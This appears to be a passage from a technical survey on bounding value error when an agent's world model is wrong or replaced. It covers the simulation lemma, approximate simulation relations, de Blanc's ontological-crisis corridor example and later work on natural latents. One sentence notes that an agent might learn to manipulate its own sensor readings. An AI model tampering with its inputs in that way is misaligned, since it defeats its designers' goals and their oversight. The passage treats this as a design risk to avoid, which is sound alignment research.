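Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, discuss the form that is now usual. Let all rewards lie between 0 and 1, and suppose for simplicity that the model predicts them correctly. Let p be the largest probability, at any state, that the two processes move to different next states under the best coupling. This is a mismatch probability like the one in the section on random disturbances, but with ε = 0. The usual form bounds the value error by

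γp/(1 − γ)².

Lobel and Parr show that this bound overstates the error because it adds a further p at every step, until the total exceeds 1. In fact, the two processes are still in the same state after t steps with probability at least (1 − p)ᵗ. Using this instead gives

1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − p)).

They prove that no smaller bound holds in general. In their example, the real process stays forever in a state with reward 1, while the model leaves it with probability p at each step and never earns anything again. With γ = 0.95, the largest possible error is 20, and the bounds are:

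| p | Usual form | Tight form |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 3.8 | 3.2 |
| 0.05 | 19 | 9.7 |
| 0.1 | 38 | 13.1 |

They also show that if an agent finds the best policy for the model and uses it in the real process, it loses at most twice the bound, by the same argument that gave 2B. One assumption is enough for both directions here because the processes share their states and actions.

The simulation lemma starts from the error in a single step, which an agent can estimate from data, and then has to account for how that error accumulates over many steps. The bound B starts from an approximate simulation relation, which already bounds the output gap at all times, so only the rewards have to be added up. Raising γ from 0.95 to 0.975 doubles the effective horizon. B then doubles from 8 to 16, while the tight bound for p = 0.01 rises from 3.2 to 11.2.

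Neither approach is always better. Consider the slightly wrong model from the first section, ẋ = −1.001x for a real system ẋ = −x, with steps of one time unit. From any nonzero state, the model's next state differs from the real one, so p is 1 and the lemma's bound is the largest possible error. But ε is 0.0004, so with L = 1 the value error is at most 0.008. Now suppose a model is exact except that the real system breaks down with probability 0.01 at each step. The lemma gives a bound of 3.2, whereas any ε that covers every run must be at least as large as the gap between the model and the real system after a breakdown.

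*Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) takes Lobel and Parr's result to mean that further progress requires training models for a different objective, not a sharper analysis. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* considers a model that predicts the final reward directly instead of simulating H steps and scoring the result. This removes the factor H from the error bound, but the agent then needs evidence that the direct predictions are accurate.

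### An agent that replaces its model

So far, the reward has been a function of outputs that both models share. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) asks what an agent should do if its goal refers to the states of a model it no longer believes. He calls the model an ontology and the goal a utility function, which assigns a number to each state. For example, an agent that knows only classical physics may aim to keep a region at a certain temperature, which it defines by the motion of atoms. If it switches to a quantum model in which atoms are not basic objects, the definition no longer applies directly.

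One way to avoid the problem is to define utility over the agent's sensor readings, which stay the same when the model changes. De Blanc rejects this because designers care about what happens in the world, and sensor readings are only a proxy that the agent might learn to manipulate.

His proposal covers models with finitely many hidden states. For each action x, a matrix Tˣ gives the probabilities of moving from one state to another, and a matrix A gives the probability of each sensor reading in each state. The old model has matrices T₀ˣ and A₀, and the new one has T₁ˣ and A₁. Both models have the same actions and possible readings.

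The agent looks for a map φ that turns each new state into a probability distribution over old states. The utility of a new state is the average utility of the old states, weighted by those probabilities. De Blanc wants φ to depend only on the structure of the models, not on the names of the states. If the models are identical apart from the names, φ should match their states one to one, and if they are nearly identical, φ should be close to such a matching.

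To find φ, he adds a map ψ from old states to new ones and asks how well each model can stand in for the other:

ψT₀ˣφ ≈ T₁ˣ,  φT₁ˣψ ≈ T₀ˣ,  A₀φ ≈ A₁,  A₁ψ ≈ A₀.

The first condition says that translating a new state into the old model, applying action x there and translating back should give nearly the right prediction. The second does the same in reverse, and the last two compare sensor readings. De Blanc describes this as a combination of bisimulation with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how badly one probability distribution predicts samples from another. He adds up the divergences for all states and actions, and a program adjusts φ and ψ to make the total as small as it can. (The formula he prints for the total has an extra map in each sensor term. The matrix sizes would not fit in his own example, so the terms above are presumably the intended ones.)

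In the example, an agent believes that it is in a corridor of four cells and then learns that there are five. It can move left or right, and it can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or at neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. The program found several local optima, maps that no small change improves. The best result of ten runs maps the new cells as follows:

| New cell | Old cell |
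|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, each with probability of about ½ |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 4 |

The new right end gets a utility of 1 and every other cell gets 0, which de Blanc considers the most natural answer. A utility that rose by 1 from each old cell to the next would become 0, 1, 1.5, 2 and 3.

De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it is computationally intractable for large models. He leaves open how to handle new sensors or motors, time steps of different lengths, continuous models, and larger models with internal structure. He also questions separating uncertainty about which model is right from uncertainty about the state within a model.

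### A best match and a certified match

De Blanc's criterion ranks all possible maps, so it always gives a best match, even when the models fit badly. An approximate simulation relation certifies a precision ε, and for a given ε there may be no such relation. The corridor example shows how much the two can differ.

Let the output be the sensor reading, and let any two different readings be at distance 1. For any ε below 1, related states must have the same reading, so the left end of one corridor can be related only to the left end of the other. Three moves to the right from there take the agent to the right end of the old corridor but not of the new one, so neither model can match the other. Choosing different actions does not help, because the new corridor takes at least four moves to cross, and the old one cannot be crossed in exactly four without touching an end on the way. With ε = 1,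 every pair of states is related, so the relation is useless.

The old plan can still be good despite the failure. With γ = 0.95, the plan "keep moving right" has a predicted value of 17.1 from the left end. In the new corridor it reaches the goal one step later and earns 16.3. The relation compares outputs at the same step, so this one-step delay counts as a complete mismatch.

The best match, however, has no useful guarantee. The matrix ψT₀ˣφ describes moves between new cells, so we can apply the simulation lemma to it and T₁ˣ. With the published maps, moving left from new cell 4 leads to cell 2 with probability 0.715, although it should always lead to cell 3. The largest mismatch probability is about 0.73, which gives a bound of 18.7 out of a possible 20. De Blanc notes that translating a state into the other model and back nearly recovers the original information. This holds for the end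 cells, but the middle cell returns to itself with a probability of only 0.28.

A search for the best match can therefore find a candidate translation, but the agent needs a separate argument for how much value it might lose by using that translation.

Approximate simulation does not solve de Blanc's problem either, because it assumes an output space on which the goal can be defined for both models. His two models share the sensor readings, but the utility is defined on the hidden states. This difficulty is easy to miss in the corridor example, because the right end has its own sensor reading, and a reward of 1 for that reading would carry over without any map. A goal such as "stand in the second cell" would not, and a relation that compares only readings cannot guarantee that this goal, or any other goal about variables outside the output, is preserved.

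We could make the cell's position the output, but then we have to place both corridors on one scale. There are at least two reasonable ways to do this:

| Assumption | Positions of the new cells | ε | New cell at the old right end |
|---|---|---|---|
| both corridors have the same length | 0, 0.75, 1.5, 2.25, 3 | 0.75 | 5 |
| all cells have the same width | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1 | 4 |

The old cells are at 0, 1, 2 and 3, and the agent starts at the left end in both models. Each placement gives an approximate bisimulation, but the placements give different answers for where the agent should stand. De Blanc mentions the second answer, one step from the right end, as a less plausible possibility. The theory can certify ε once someone has chosen a scale, but that choice already determines what the old goal means in the new model. A smaller ε is not enough reason to prefer one meaning to another.

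### Later work on approximate translation

In a 2011 online discussion, *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems by Peter de Blanc*, one commenter asked why de Blanc had chosen the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which changes if the two distributions are swapped. De Blanc's total, however, stays the same if the two models and the two maps are swapped together. A more serious drawback is that the divergence does not obey the triangle inequality, so de Blanc's totals need not add when an agent changes its model repeatedly, as the precisions of approximate simulations do. Another commenter thought it premature to look for specific algorithms while many philosophical questions about choosing a model remained open.

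*Extension & Universality* (2015) proposes testing a change of model by checking whether, under the best map in roughly de Blanc's sense, utilities stay mostly the same and the best decision remains the best. The first condition does not guarantee the second because, as with the two doors, a small error in the utilities can change the decision unless the best option beats the next best by more than twice that error.

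*Underlying model of an imperfect morphism* (Armstrong, 2021) starts with two models, each with its own probabilities, and a relation between their possible worlds. If the probabilities fit the relation exactly, both models are partial views of one underlying model. Armstrong extends this to relations that fit only approximately, and *Generalised models* continues the work for cases where either model may be wrong. The method compares the probabilities of worlds, so it does not bound how far two trajectories diverge.

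Reinforcement learning researchers have transferred policies instead of utilities. In *Using Bisimulation for Policy Transfer in MDPs*, Castro and Precup (2010) use bisimulation distances between the states of a small task and a large one to decide which actions to copy, with guarantees on the quality of the resulting policy. They find these distances too pessimistic and propose less cautious versions. The distances use the rewards of both tasks to match states, whereas de Blanc's agent has no rewards in its new model until it has found the match.

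Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, give conditions under which a concept is certain to carry over. Two agents make the same predictions about some observables, but explain them with different hidden variables. The first agent's variable is guaranteed to be a function of the second's, whatever variable the second uses, if and only if it meets two conditions:

1. given the variable, the separate observables are independent of each other;
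2. each observable alone is enough to determine the variable.

The second agent's variable must also meet the first condition. One of their examples is the temperature of a gas in equilibrium. Distant parts of the gas are independent once the temperature is known, and the temperature can be determined from each part alone. De Blanc's agent, whose goal is to maintain a temperature, could therefore keep its goal in any new model that predicts the same observations and explains them in this way, even if that model does not include atoms.

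If the theorem's two conditions only nearly hold, the second agent's variable still leaves little uncertainty about the first's, as measured by entropy. If the first agent's variable has finitely many values and the remaining entropy is h (in natural-logarithm units), the best guess of its value is wrong with probability at most h. A utility between 0 and 1 that depends only on this variable, computed from this guess, is then off by at most h on average.

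Wentworth and Lorell allow errors in the two conditions but still assume that the agents agree on the observables. The two corridors violate this assumption because they predict different readings after three moves to the right.
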